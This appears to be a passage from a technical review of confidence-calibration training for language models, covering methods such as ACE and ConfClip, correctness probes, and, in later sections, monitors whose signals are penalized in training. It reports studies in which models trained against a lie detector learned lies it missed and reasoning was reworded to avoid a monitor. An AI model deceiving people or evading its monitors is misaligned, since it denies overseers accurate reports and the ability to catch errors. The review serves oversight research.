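| Kind of error | Probability since training began | Example | Penalty multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | Has risen | c = 2 | 3.13 |
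| Exploratory | About the same | c = 0 | 1.69 |
| Self-correcting | Has fallen | c = −3 | 1.05 |

"Confidence" in this paper means growth in an answer's probability during training, not output probability, stated confidence or internal confidence. A wrong answer whose probability was 0.9 before training and is still 0.9 gets c = 0 and counts as exploratory. One that has risen from 0.001 to 0.01 gets c = 2.3, counts as overconfident and has twice the multiplier of the first. ACE therefore targets mistakes that training has reinforced and does not single out confident errors that the model already made before training.

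Xu and colleagues trained three models on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of math problems, and tested them on MATH-500 and AIME 2025. The table shows MATH-500 results, averaged over five training runs.

| Model | Pass@1, GRPO → ACE | Pass@8, GRPO → ACE | Pass@32, GRPO → ACE | Pass@32 before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 73.4% → 74.2% | 86.2% → 88.9% | 91.3% → 94.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 69.4% → 70.1% | 82.5% → 84.5% | 88.6% → 91.1% | 90.6% |
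| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.9% → 54.1% | 71.8% → 73.5% | 79.3% → 81.5% | 84.8% |

ACE's improvement in Pass@1 is within the uncertainty of the runs, but its improvement in Pass@32 is clear. GRPO had lowered Pass@32 in all three models. ACE reversed the loss in both Qwen models and recovered less than half of it in Llama. On the much smaller AIME 2025 benchmark, ACE raised Pass@32 by 1.2 to 2.7 points over GRPO. Adding ACE to DAPO, a variant of GRPO that already protects variety, raised Pass@32 on MATH-500 by 1.2 to 1.7 points.

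These results show that the models found right answers to more problems when given many attempts. They don't show better calibration, and the experiments include no ECE, Brier score or AUROC. The closest measure is the share of wrong responses with c above zero, which stayed lower under ACE than under GRPO at every checkpoint. ACE penalizes this quantity, so a lower share was expected. The share would also be lower if every response, right or wrong, gained less probability during training. Ruling this out would require reporting c for right responses as well.

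It is also unclear how selective the penalty was. According to the description of the experiments, c was divided by the number of tokens in the response, but according to a note on the implementation, the main experiments used the undivided sum. For a 500-token response with a total c of 50, the multiplier is 51 with the sum but only 1.74 with the average, barely above the 1.69 for an error whose probability hasn't changed.

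If the researchers used the average, ACE may have worked largely by increasing the penalty on all errors by about 70%. Zhu, Xia and colleagues had already found that giving more weight to all wrong answers improves Pass@k. An ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is consistent with this explanation. Replacing Softplus with max(0, c), which adds nothing to the penalty when c is zero or below, gave a Pass@32 of 93.1%, between GRPO's 91.3% and ACE's 94.3%. The ablation didn't include a run that multiplied every penalty by 1.69, which would have helped to settle the question.

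### ConfClip: weighting the reward by output probability

*CONFCLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines confidence, s, as the current output probability of the whole response, adjusted for length, rather than how much that probability has grown. In the basic version, a right response gets +s and a wrong one gets −s, so both the reward for a right answer and the penalty for an error increase with confidence.

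This looks balanced, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. If a response has a chance p of being right, the average reward is:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = ps - (1-p)s = (2p-1)\,s$$

The reward is highest at s = 1 when p is above 0.5 and at s = 0 when p is below 0.5, so it favors complete certainty in an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that a model may settle on wrong answers with low confidence, because GRPO compares each reward with its group's average. Suppose the model gives seven responses to a hard question. One is right with s = 0.2, three are wrong with s = 0.9, and three are wrong with s = 0.1. The average reward is −0.4, so the right response is 0.6 above average. The three unsure wrong responses are each 0.3 above average, for a total of 0.9, so together they affect the update more than the right response does. The outcome resembles confidence reward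 hacking, but here the comparison within the group helps produce it.

ConfClip addresses this by limiting rewards to between 0.8 and 1 for right responses and between −1 and −0.8 for wrong ones. In the example, every wrong response then falls below the average, and only the right one is reinforced. When Zhang and colleagues removed the limits in an ablation, the model produced only wrong answers after a few steps, but its confidence fell by several orders of magnitude, so its count of confident errors would have been zero.

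With the limits in place, ConfClip raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 63.1% to 64.3% on MATH and from 78.4% to 79.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. The paper doesn't measure calibration. In the ablation, the model was about as confident with the full method as with ordinary training, so there is little reason to think the method corrected overconfidence.

The limits also don't protect the model from wrong reference answers. If the model never produces the wrong reference answer, all its responses to that question are marked wrong. Under ordinary GRPO, they get equal rewards and so provide no training signal. Under ConfClip, responses with s above 0.8 still get different rewards, and training favors the less confident ones, even if all of them are actually right.

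## Whether stated confidence matches what the model internally represents

A calibration reward can improve a model's stated confidence by improving its internal estimate of whether it is right, or by teaching it to state an estimate it already had. A badly designed penalty could also lower stated confidence without changing the internal estimate. Researchers can't tell which of these has happened from the model's answers alone, so they train probes on its internal activations.

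### How a correctness probe works

Researchers ask the model thousands of questions and mark each answer right or wrong. For each answer they also record the activations h at one layer and one position in the text. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b, so that the probe's estimate of the chance of being right is:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Fitting the probe minimizes the logarithmic loss, a proper scoring rule, and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Researchers usually fit probes at many layers, choose the best one on a validation set, and test it on unseen questions.

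Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained such a probe on answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using the activations just before the model gives its answer. With Qwen3-14B, ECE on new TriviaQA questions was 0.015 for the probe and 0.178 for stated confidence. On EntityQuestions, a dataset the probe wasn't trained on, the figures were 0.014 and 0.529. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared probes with stated confidence in five open models. After the model had answered, the best probes had a higher AUROC than stated confidence, by 0.10 on factual questions, 0.07 on mathematics and 0.15 on logic.

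AUROC is a fairer comparison than ECE because a probe learns its scale from thousands of right-or-wrong labels, while stated confidence usually isn't fitted to any. When Xi and colleagues used TriviaQA labels to correct the scale of stated confidence, its ECE on that dataset fell to 0.013, slightly better than the probe's. But the correction didn't transfer well to three other datasets, where its average ECE was 0.274, against about 0.06 for the probe.

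### What a probe can't show

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about correctness. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, let alone that it has anything like a belief about its answer. Activations also encode the question, so the probe may be detecting how hard the question is.

Ghosh and colleagues checked for this by training a second classifier that saw only the words of the question. Their probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, not whether an answer was right. At the first layer where the probe became informative, the word-based classifier beat it in nine of 11 combinations of model and factual question set. The probe at the best layer beat the classifier in all 11, although picking the best of 21 depths favors the probe.

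Xi and colleagues found that their probes mostly separated questions the model could answer from questions it couldn't. When they compared only answers to the same question, the probes' AUROC was about 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for Ministral-3-8B. The probes are therefore good enough for deciding which answers a person should check, but they are little help in choosing the best of several answers to one question.

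What the probe learned to predict also matters. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced one earlier result with a wrong one. Probes detected the corrupted problems with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model settings. But the probes' scores predicted no better than chance whether the inserted error would spoil an answer that the model otherwise got right (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53). When asked for their confidence, the models almost always chose the top or bottom of the scale, and they were wrong about equally often at both.

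This is weaker evidence of hidden self-knowledge than the title suggests. The probe learned to detect corrupted problems, and every problem in the second test was corrupted, so there was little reason to expect its score to vary with the outcome. A probe trained directly on correctness might have done better.

Goel and colleagues also had the models redo the corrupted step. The probe then flagged 32% to 39% of problems, down from 96% to 100%, but accuracy did not improve by a similar amount. They therefore claim only that the information can be decoded from the activations, not that it causes the wrong answers. To establish a cause, researchers would have to change the activations directly and check whether the answer or the stated confidence also changes.

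### A calibration reward and its effect inside the model

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, examined a model's internal representations before and after calibration training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer factual questions and then state a confidence p. A right answer earned 2p − p² and a wrong one −p², which is the RLCR reward multiplied out.

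| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.869 | 0.403 |
| ECE | 0.383 | 0.049 |
| Brier score | 0.504 | 0.166 |
| Wrong answers with stated confidence above 0.7 | 88.6% | 3.9% |

The first ECE figure must be wrong or come from a different set of answers than the confidence and accuracy figures. ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which was 0.52 before training. The true improvement was therefore probably larger than the table shows.

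Average confidence fell by more than half, so lowering confidence uniformly would explain much of the drop in confident errors. But the model's confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Before training, its average confidence was 0.09 higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Afterward, it was 0.16 to 0.36 higher, depending on the dataset. Guo and colleagues also sampled repeated attempts at each question. Where the model stated a confidence of 0.7 or more, the share of right attempts rose from 24% before training to 78% after. Where it stated less than 0.3, 10% were right after training.

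The overall ECE understates how miscalibrated the trained model is on single datasets. On TriviaQA, the model was right 68% of the time with an average confidence of about 0.48. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, it was right 28% of the time with an average confidence of about 0.44. It was underconfident on the easier dataset and overconfident on the harder one, and these errors partly cancel when the datasets are pooled.

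Guo and colleagues then examined where in the network the change had happened. They used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, to see which confidence digit each layer favored. Before training, the late layers favored high digits after both right and wrong answers. After training, they favored low digits for many wrong answers and more moderate digits for right ones.

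A second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. At the position where the model writes its confidence, CKA between the original and trained models stayed close to 1 in every layer. Replacing the activations at that position barely changed the output, while replacing them at random points in the reasoning changed it more. This suggests that the model forms its estimate while reasoning and only states it at the end. Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a structure already present in the original model.

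The behavioral results are good evidence of recalibration. The internal evidence fits the idea that training mostly improved how the model puts its internal confidence into words, but doesn't prove it. A logit lens on the confidence digit shows which number the model is about to write, so it largely repeats the behavioral result. CKA compares the overall geometry and could stay near 1 even if the few directions that carry information about correctness had changed. The researchers didn't train a correctness probe on this model before and after training, which would have tested the idea more directly.

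They also trained a second model to write a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. A right answer earned a reward of 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, and a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. Using the marker therefore earns more on average whenever the chance of being right is below 57%. In this second model, CKA fell steadily in the late layers, although the weights had changed by about as much as in the first.

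This deeper change only slightly improved how well the marker separated wrong answers from right ones. In the published results, the marker appeared in 46% of wrong answers and 3% of right ones before training, and in 82% and 36% afterward. The gap grew only from 43 to 46 percentage points, so the model had mainly learned to use the marker more often.

### Whether a gap survives a calibration reward

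In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a forecasting model's stated confidence had about twice the expected calibration error (ECE) of a probe on its activations. This would be a counterexample if the model was trained with a calibration reward, because the reward would have left a gap between what the model states and what its activations contain. It is unclear whether the model was trained with such a reward.

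The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is Qwen3-8B trained further on a public set of forecasting questions. The dataset's prompts state the reward: −(1 − p)² for a right answer and −1 − p² for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward minus 1. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025) introduced the dataset and trained OpenForecaster-8B with a reward of this type, combining accuracy with an adapted Brier score. *Curating the Future* reports that OpenForecaster-8B became better calibrated, including on other benchmarks.

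But the Eternis model is a different model. The forecaster study describes the model's training only as based on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The prompts suggest that the training included a calibration reward, but the closing remarks list calibration-aware rewards as a next step for research, which suggests it didn't. Because it's unclear whether the model was trained with such a reward, the gap can't count as evidence that such rewards fail.

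The gap is also mostly a matter of scale, since the probe ranked forecasts no better than stated confidence did. The model's average confidence was about 0.50 and its accuracy about 37%, and a fixed correction might remove most of that error. Probes applied to the prompt alone, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. Accuracy was at least 86% when the news articles in the prompt contained the answer and around 30% when they didn't, so the probes may partly have detected whether the articles contained the answer.

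A mathematics experiment in the same study is more directly relevant to the question. The researchers compared Qwen3-8B before and after training with DCPO, the method that gives separate rewards for the answer and the confidence. They used 145 competition problems, with four responses to each.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best other signal | ECE, probe | ECE, best other signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
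| Untrained | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| After DCPO | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

Apart from the probe, output probability had the highest AUROC in both models. The lowest ECE came from output probability in the untrained model and from stated confidence after DCPO, each with its scale corrected. The probe's AUROC lead over output probability shrank from 0.143 in the untrained model to 0.064 after DCPO. So even after calibration training, the activations held information about correctness that neither stated confidence nor output probability fully conveyed.

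The probe's AUROC rose, so there is no sign that training damaged the internal estimate. The rise is not enough to conclude that training improved it, because the two models gave different answers, only the trained one had to state a confidence, and the questions used to train the probes overlapped with those used for DCPO.

### Training a model to state its probe's estimate

If a model's activations already contain a good estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, a developer can teach the model to report it. Xi and colleagues do this with a method called probe-guided self-distillation (Probe-SD). The model answers each training question 20 times, and the probe scores every response. The researchers replace the stated confidence in each response, including any figure in the reasoning, with the probe's score. They use another language model to discard responses whose wording no longer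 fits the new number, then fine-tune the base version of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining responses. The fine-tuned model states its confidence without a probe.

The table shows results for Qwen3-14B, averaged over three datasets that played no part in training.

| Confidence in the training responses | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| (Original model) | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Left unchanged | 0.522 | 0.723 |
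| Share of the model's samples that were right | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe's score for each response | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe's average score for the question | 0.099 | 0.785 |

The second row rules out fine-tuning itself as the cause. The third row is more surprising, because the share of right samples measured the model's performance on each training question more accurately, yet taught the model less. Xi and colleagues suggest that a model can learn to report what its activations encode but can only memorize the rest, which doesn't help with new questions. If they are right, calibration training works largely by improving how the model translates its internal representations into stated confidence, which would fit Guo and colleagues' account.

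ConfTuner is an existing method that trains only the final confidence figure, using a version of the Brier score. It had a higher AUROC on the new datasets than Probe-SD (0.815) and a similar ECE (0.125). But about 22% of its responses also mentioned a confidence during the reasoning, and in 28% of those the final figure differed from it by more than 20 points. This happened in 0.5% of such responses from the original model and 0.1% from Probe-SD. Training only the final figure can thus make it disagree with a confidence stated earlier in the same response, and a person who reads both won't know which to trust.

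A model's stated and internal confidence can agree and both be wrong. In a multiple-choice test, Xi and colleagues asked each question four times with the options in different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave that answer an average confidence of 0.67, and every other signal was between 0.65 and 0.89. A model that accurately reported its internal confidence would therefore still give these wrong answers fairly confidently. Removing these confident errors requires better knowledge or a better internal estimate.

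### How the prompt and the measure change the result

Any claim that stated and internal confidence disagree depends on how the model was asked for its confidence. Ghosh and colleagues asked in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. In the third, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned nothing, so answering was better than passing only if the model had more than a two-thirds chance of being right.

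The three versions barely agreed. Their rank correlations, which are 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, were between −0.07 and 0.25. When a model gave a number of 90 or higher, it still chose to pass 27% of the time. The measured gap between stated and internal confidence could therefore be larger or smaller depending on which version of the prompt a researcher used.

The choice of measure matters as much. When Ghosh and colleagues sorted answers into 10 bins, the ECE was almost the same for the probe (0.034) and stated confidence (0.033). With 15 bins, stated confidence looked clearly better, at 0.037 compared with 0.050 for the probe. Resolution favored the probe, at 0.052 compared with 0.032 for stated confidence. The Qwen2.5 models in this study had at most 7 billion parameters, so other models may behave differently.

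### A before-and-after test

A decisive test would start with one model and train two copies on the same questions, one with the penalty for confident errors and one rewarded only for correctness. The second copy is necessary because ordinary reinforcement learning also changes a model's answers and activations. Researchers would then measure stated confidence, output probability, agreement across samples and the output of a correctness probe in the original model and both copies.

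Each model should have its own newly trained probe. A probe fitted to the original model may fail on a trained copy because the activations have shifted, even if the information is still there. Each probe should get the same amount of training data, and a classifier given only the question should serve as a baseline. The other three signals should also get a scale correction from the same labeled answers, so that the probe has no unfair advantage in ECE.

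The test questions should come from subjects that were not used for the penalty, the probes or the corrections. If those all used history and geography, the test could use medicine and law. A model that had only learned its average accuracy on the training subjects would then do badly. Researchers should ask for confidence with several prompts. They should also have every model judge a stored set of the original model's answers as well as its own, so that a change in the answers isn't mistaken for a change in confidence.

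Suppose that on the new subjects the original model's probe has an AUROC of 0.82 and its stated confidence 0.55. After training with the penalty, the results might be:

| AUROC, fresh probe | AUROC, stated confidence | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 0.80 | The model learned to state an estimate it already had |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | The internal estimate improved as well |
| 0.82 | 0.55, with a lower average | Confidence fell across the board, and the model still doesn't state what its activations contain |
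| 0.60 | 0.55 | Training damaged the estimate or made it harder for a probe to read |

The control copy should not show the same change, or the penalty can't be the explanation.

To identify concealment, researchers should look beyond AUROC at the wrong answers whose stated confidence fell from above 0.8 to below it. If the fresh probe also gives these answers a low chance of being right, stated confidence has moved into line with the internal estimate. If the probe still gives them 0.9, there are fewer confident errors but the internal estimate has not fallen. High output probability and the same answer in every sample would be further evidence that the internal estimate is still high, but not proof, since a model can give an answer consistently and still accurately report that the answer is doubtful.

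The test would also need more questions than these studies often use. With 145 math problems, the 95% interval for the probe's lead after DCPO ran from 0.023 to 0.109. Halving that interval would take about four times as many problems, or nearly 600, for each group of subjects judged separately.

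## What happens to a monitor whose signal is penalized

Many systems use a model's confidence to decide what to do with an answer. If confidence is low, the system may search for supporting sources, ask a person to check the answer, or withhold it. This is a simple monitor, meaning anything that reads a model's outputs or activations to flag a problem. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring can prevent harm by detecting mistakes and triggering automated safeguards or human review. But a low-confidence trigger is useful only if low-confidence answers are more likely to be wrong.

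In the hundred-question example, reviewers who check the 40 answers with the lowest stated confidence find 28 of model (a)'s 34 mistakes, and the other six reach users. Model (c) states the same confidence after every answer, so reviewers who can check only 40 answers have to pick them at random. They then find about 14 mistakes, and about 20 reach users.

A fixed threshold doesn't help, because it triggers a check on either all of model (c)'s answers or none of them. This happens if training breaks the link between confidence and error, whether or not the model intends to escape oversight.

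### Penalizing errors or penalizing flags

A company in this position could monitor the model with a probe that estimates its internal confidence from its activations. It might be tempted to use the probe in training too, since running a probe takes much less work than checking every answer. The penalty would then depend on the probe's output.

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right, and a monitor flags a share t of wrong answers and a share f of right ones. If each penalty is 1, the average penalty is:

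| What the developer penalizes | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Every error that an outside check finds | 1 − p |
| Every answer that the monitor flags | t(1 − p) + fp |
| Flagged answers that an outside check confirms are wrong | t(1 − p) |

When the penalty depends on the monitor's flags, the model can reduce it by making fewer errors or by making errors that the monitor misses. If an outside check covers every answer, only the first option remains. In the last row, cutting t from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the penalty as much as halving the number of errors. Confirming the flags protects right answers from false alarms, but it doesn't remove the incentive to make errors that the monitor misses.

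### Training with a lie detector

The closest controlled test of a penalty that depends on flags is *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025), which concerns lies. Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background information, a user's question, a truthful response and a response that contradicts the background. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to underage users, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful response describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

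The lie detector was a probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. They assumed that ordinary raters prefer an unnoticed lie to the truth, while more expensive reviewers, who check every flagged response, prefer the truth. They therefore assigned 1 to a truthful response, −1 to a lie the detector caught, and 2 to a lie it missed, and used these values to simulate raters' choices between the two responses.

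If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average reward for a lie is 2 − 3t. At t = 0.57, that is 0.29, well below the reward of 1 for telling the truth. A model that couldn't tell which lies the detector would miss should therefore tell the truth whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies.

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods, GRPO and DPO. GRPO is on-policy, meaning the model learns from responses it generates during training. A separate reward model, trained on the simulated choices, scored these responses. DPO is off-policy here, meaning the model learns only from the fixed pairs in the dataset. The table shows how often four models gave deceptive responses.

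| Training method | Lies caught by the detector used in labeling | Deceptive responses |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 22% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

In the second row, the model almost always lied, although an average lie was worth less than the truth. It had learned to tell lies that the detector missed. Across the GRPO runs, deception rose sharply to over 85% once the detector caught fewer than roughly 70% of lies. With an accurate enough detector, the same method produced mostly truthful models.

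The strength of the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, also mattered. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected deception in about 90% of responses, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. The penalty's strength made much less difference when the detector caught about 90% of lies. Cundy and Gleave doubt that such a strong penalty is practical for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models now use weaker ones.

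DPO kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. The original model was already deceptive 22% of the time, so this is a modest result, but DPO did avoid the sharp rise seen with GRPO. This is probably because the model never tried out new lies during training, so it got little information about which ones would succeed. Making GRPO's optimization more effective, by giving it a better reward model trained on the exact values, generally increased deception at the same detection rate.

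In a preliminary variant, the researchers skipped the expensive review and gave every flagged response −1, whether or not it was a lie. With 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful responses, a detector that catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of truthful responses would save 48,600 reviews. The results were similar until the detection rate reached about 90%, when deception rose again. The researchers suggest that false alarms, which are more common at high detection rates, revealed more about how the detector worked. The rise may depend heavily on a single run.

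The experiment rewarded an undetected lie twice as much as the truth. A penalty on confident errors doesn't reward a wrong answer above a right one, so these results don't imply that it would teach a model to deceive. The incentives would be closer to the experiment's if human raters scored the answers and preferred confident ones that they couldn't check.

The lie-detector task was easier in another respect, because the truth was always in the prompt and the model could always avoid the penalty by reporting it. A model that doesn't know the answer to a question can't do this, so training may be more likely to change the monitored signal instead.

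### Rewarding a model with hallucination probes

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used probes in training with more success. Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model, was given prompts that asked for long factual answers, and each answer contained about 64 checkable claims. Two monitoring probes found these claims and estimated the chance that each was a hallucination. When the estimate reached 0.7, the model had to maintain, retract or correct the claim.

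Two other probes provide the reward. One estimates whether a retraction properly withdraws the false claim, and the other whether a correction fixes it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search, had labeled the training data for all four probes. Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 steps of training with Gemini as the grader would have cost about $344,000, while computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800.

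Models trained against a monitor that reads their internal representations can learn to defeat it. To make this harder, the researchers ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training. Training could then change the text the model wrote, but not how the frozen copy represented that text.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%, using the best of 32 attempts at each correction or retraction. Prasad and colleagues divide this reduction into three parts:

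| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fewer hallucinations in the trained model's own answers | 10 |
| Fewer hallucinations later in an answer, after the system inserted a correction or retraction | 35 |
| Hallucinations that corrections or retractions resolved | 13 |

If a developer turned off the probes after training, only the 10% reduction would remain. Even without any training, monitoring the original model and inserting corrections gave a reduction of around 31%. So most of the 58% reduction comes from continued monitoring, and the result is weak evidence on whether a penalty can make a model's unaided answers more reliable.

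Training didn't reward or penalize the monitoring probes' scores, and the probes remained useful afterward. When the system inserted corrections, 85% of the claims the probes flagged were real hallucinations, and the probes caught 56% of all hallucinations. Without insertion, 88% of flagged claims were real hallucinations, and the probes caught 61% of the total. In an earlier validation test on the original model, the probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94. That test used a different measure and gave the probe claims that Gemini had already located, so comparing the results doesn't show whether training made monitoring less accurate.

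The two reward probes are a better test, because training did optimize their scores. When the researchers used them to select the best of 32 attempts, the share of successful corrections and retractions was essentially the same whether the probes ran on the original model's activations or the trained model's, though this comparison used only one training run. The success rate as judged by Gemini also rose during training, so the model was not just finding text that the probes scored too highly. But Gemini had also labeled the probes' training data, so its mistakes could affect both the reward and the evaluation. Prasad and colleagues audited some of the labels by hand for this reason.

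The model averaged 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so making fewer claims does not explain the 10% reduction. Scores on standard benchmarks were also similar, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Prasad and colleagues conclude that it was easier for the model to learn the desired behavior than to evade the probe, and that more optimization might change this. Freezing the probe probably isn't enough to prevent evasion, since Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's activations and training with GRPO still produced lies that it missed. The rewards may explain more of the difference between the two results. In the hallucination experiment, a false correction that fooled the probe could earn at most as much as a true one, whereas in Cundy and Gleave's experiment an undetected lie earned more than the truth.

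Even a monitor that still works after training can leave many errors uncorrected. The probes caught 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model properly corrected or retracted 58% of those. About two thirds of all its hallucinations were therefore missed or badly handled.

### Testing a monitor after training

Developers are likely to rely more on monitors that read activations. Anthropic's interpretability team is concerned that monitors that read only a model's text will become less effective, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Tools that translate activations into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

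*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. It uses two copies of a language model, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed the tool's findings with other methods.

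A drop in the number of flags can mean that errors have become rarer or that the monitor has stopped finding them. Checking the flagged answers may not reveal which. Suppose a probe monitors 1,000 answers before and after training that penalizes its flags:

| | Answers flagged | Errors among them | Errors the probe missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 400 | 280 | 60 |
| After, if errors became rarer | 100 | 70 | 15 |
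| After, if the probe now misses most errors | 100 | 70 | 270 |

In all three cases, 70% of the flagged answers are wrong. A random sample of 100 unflagged answers would distinguish the last two, because it would contain about two errors if the model had improved and about 30 if the probe had stopped working. Developers should therefore spend part of their budget for outside checks on answers that the monitor does not flag.

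If the monitor has become less accurate, fitting a new one may help. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained a model against probes that detect toxic text. Fitting new probes after training restored high accuracy, but using a more varied set of probes had little practical benefit. Probe-based preference training with DPO also preserved detection better than classifier-based methods. This was an initial study of one behavior, but its DPO result fits Cundy and Gleave's more favorable results with that method.

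A new threshold may also be enough. In Cundy and Gleave's most deceptive model, nearly all the lies scored below the detector's original threshold, but many still scored well above truthful responses. A lower threshold would have caught more lies but also raised more false alarms. A developer would need newly labeled responses from the trained model to choose the new threshold, because the model's lies no longer resembled those in the original data.

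Some measures should stay out of training altogether so that developers can check whether a model has adapted to the detector, as Cundy and Gleave recommend. A developer who trains stated confidence, for example, could reserve a correctness probe and agreement among sampled answers for evaluation. These measures gradually lose their independence if the developer keeps discarding models that score badly on them, because this selection, like training, favors models that score well. A final test on new questions, with answers checked by a source that had no role in training, reduces this problem.

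The same caution applies to the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect the ability to monitor this reasoning. Cundy and Gleave describe an earlier experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalized reasoning that revealed a plan to exploit the reward. The reasoning then changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

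Developers should also report accuracy and abstentions beside any confidence measure, but they should interpret lower accuracy carefully. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that most methods for training a model to forget hazardous information seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Che and colleagues' abstaining model could likewise still produce the right answers.
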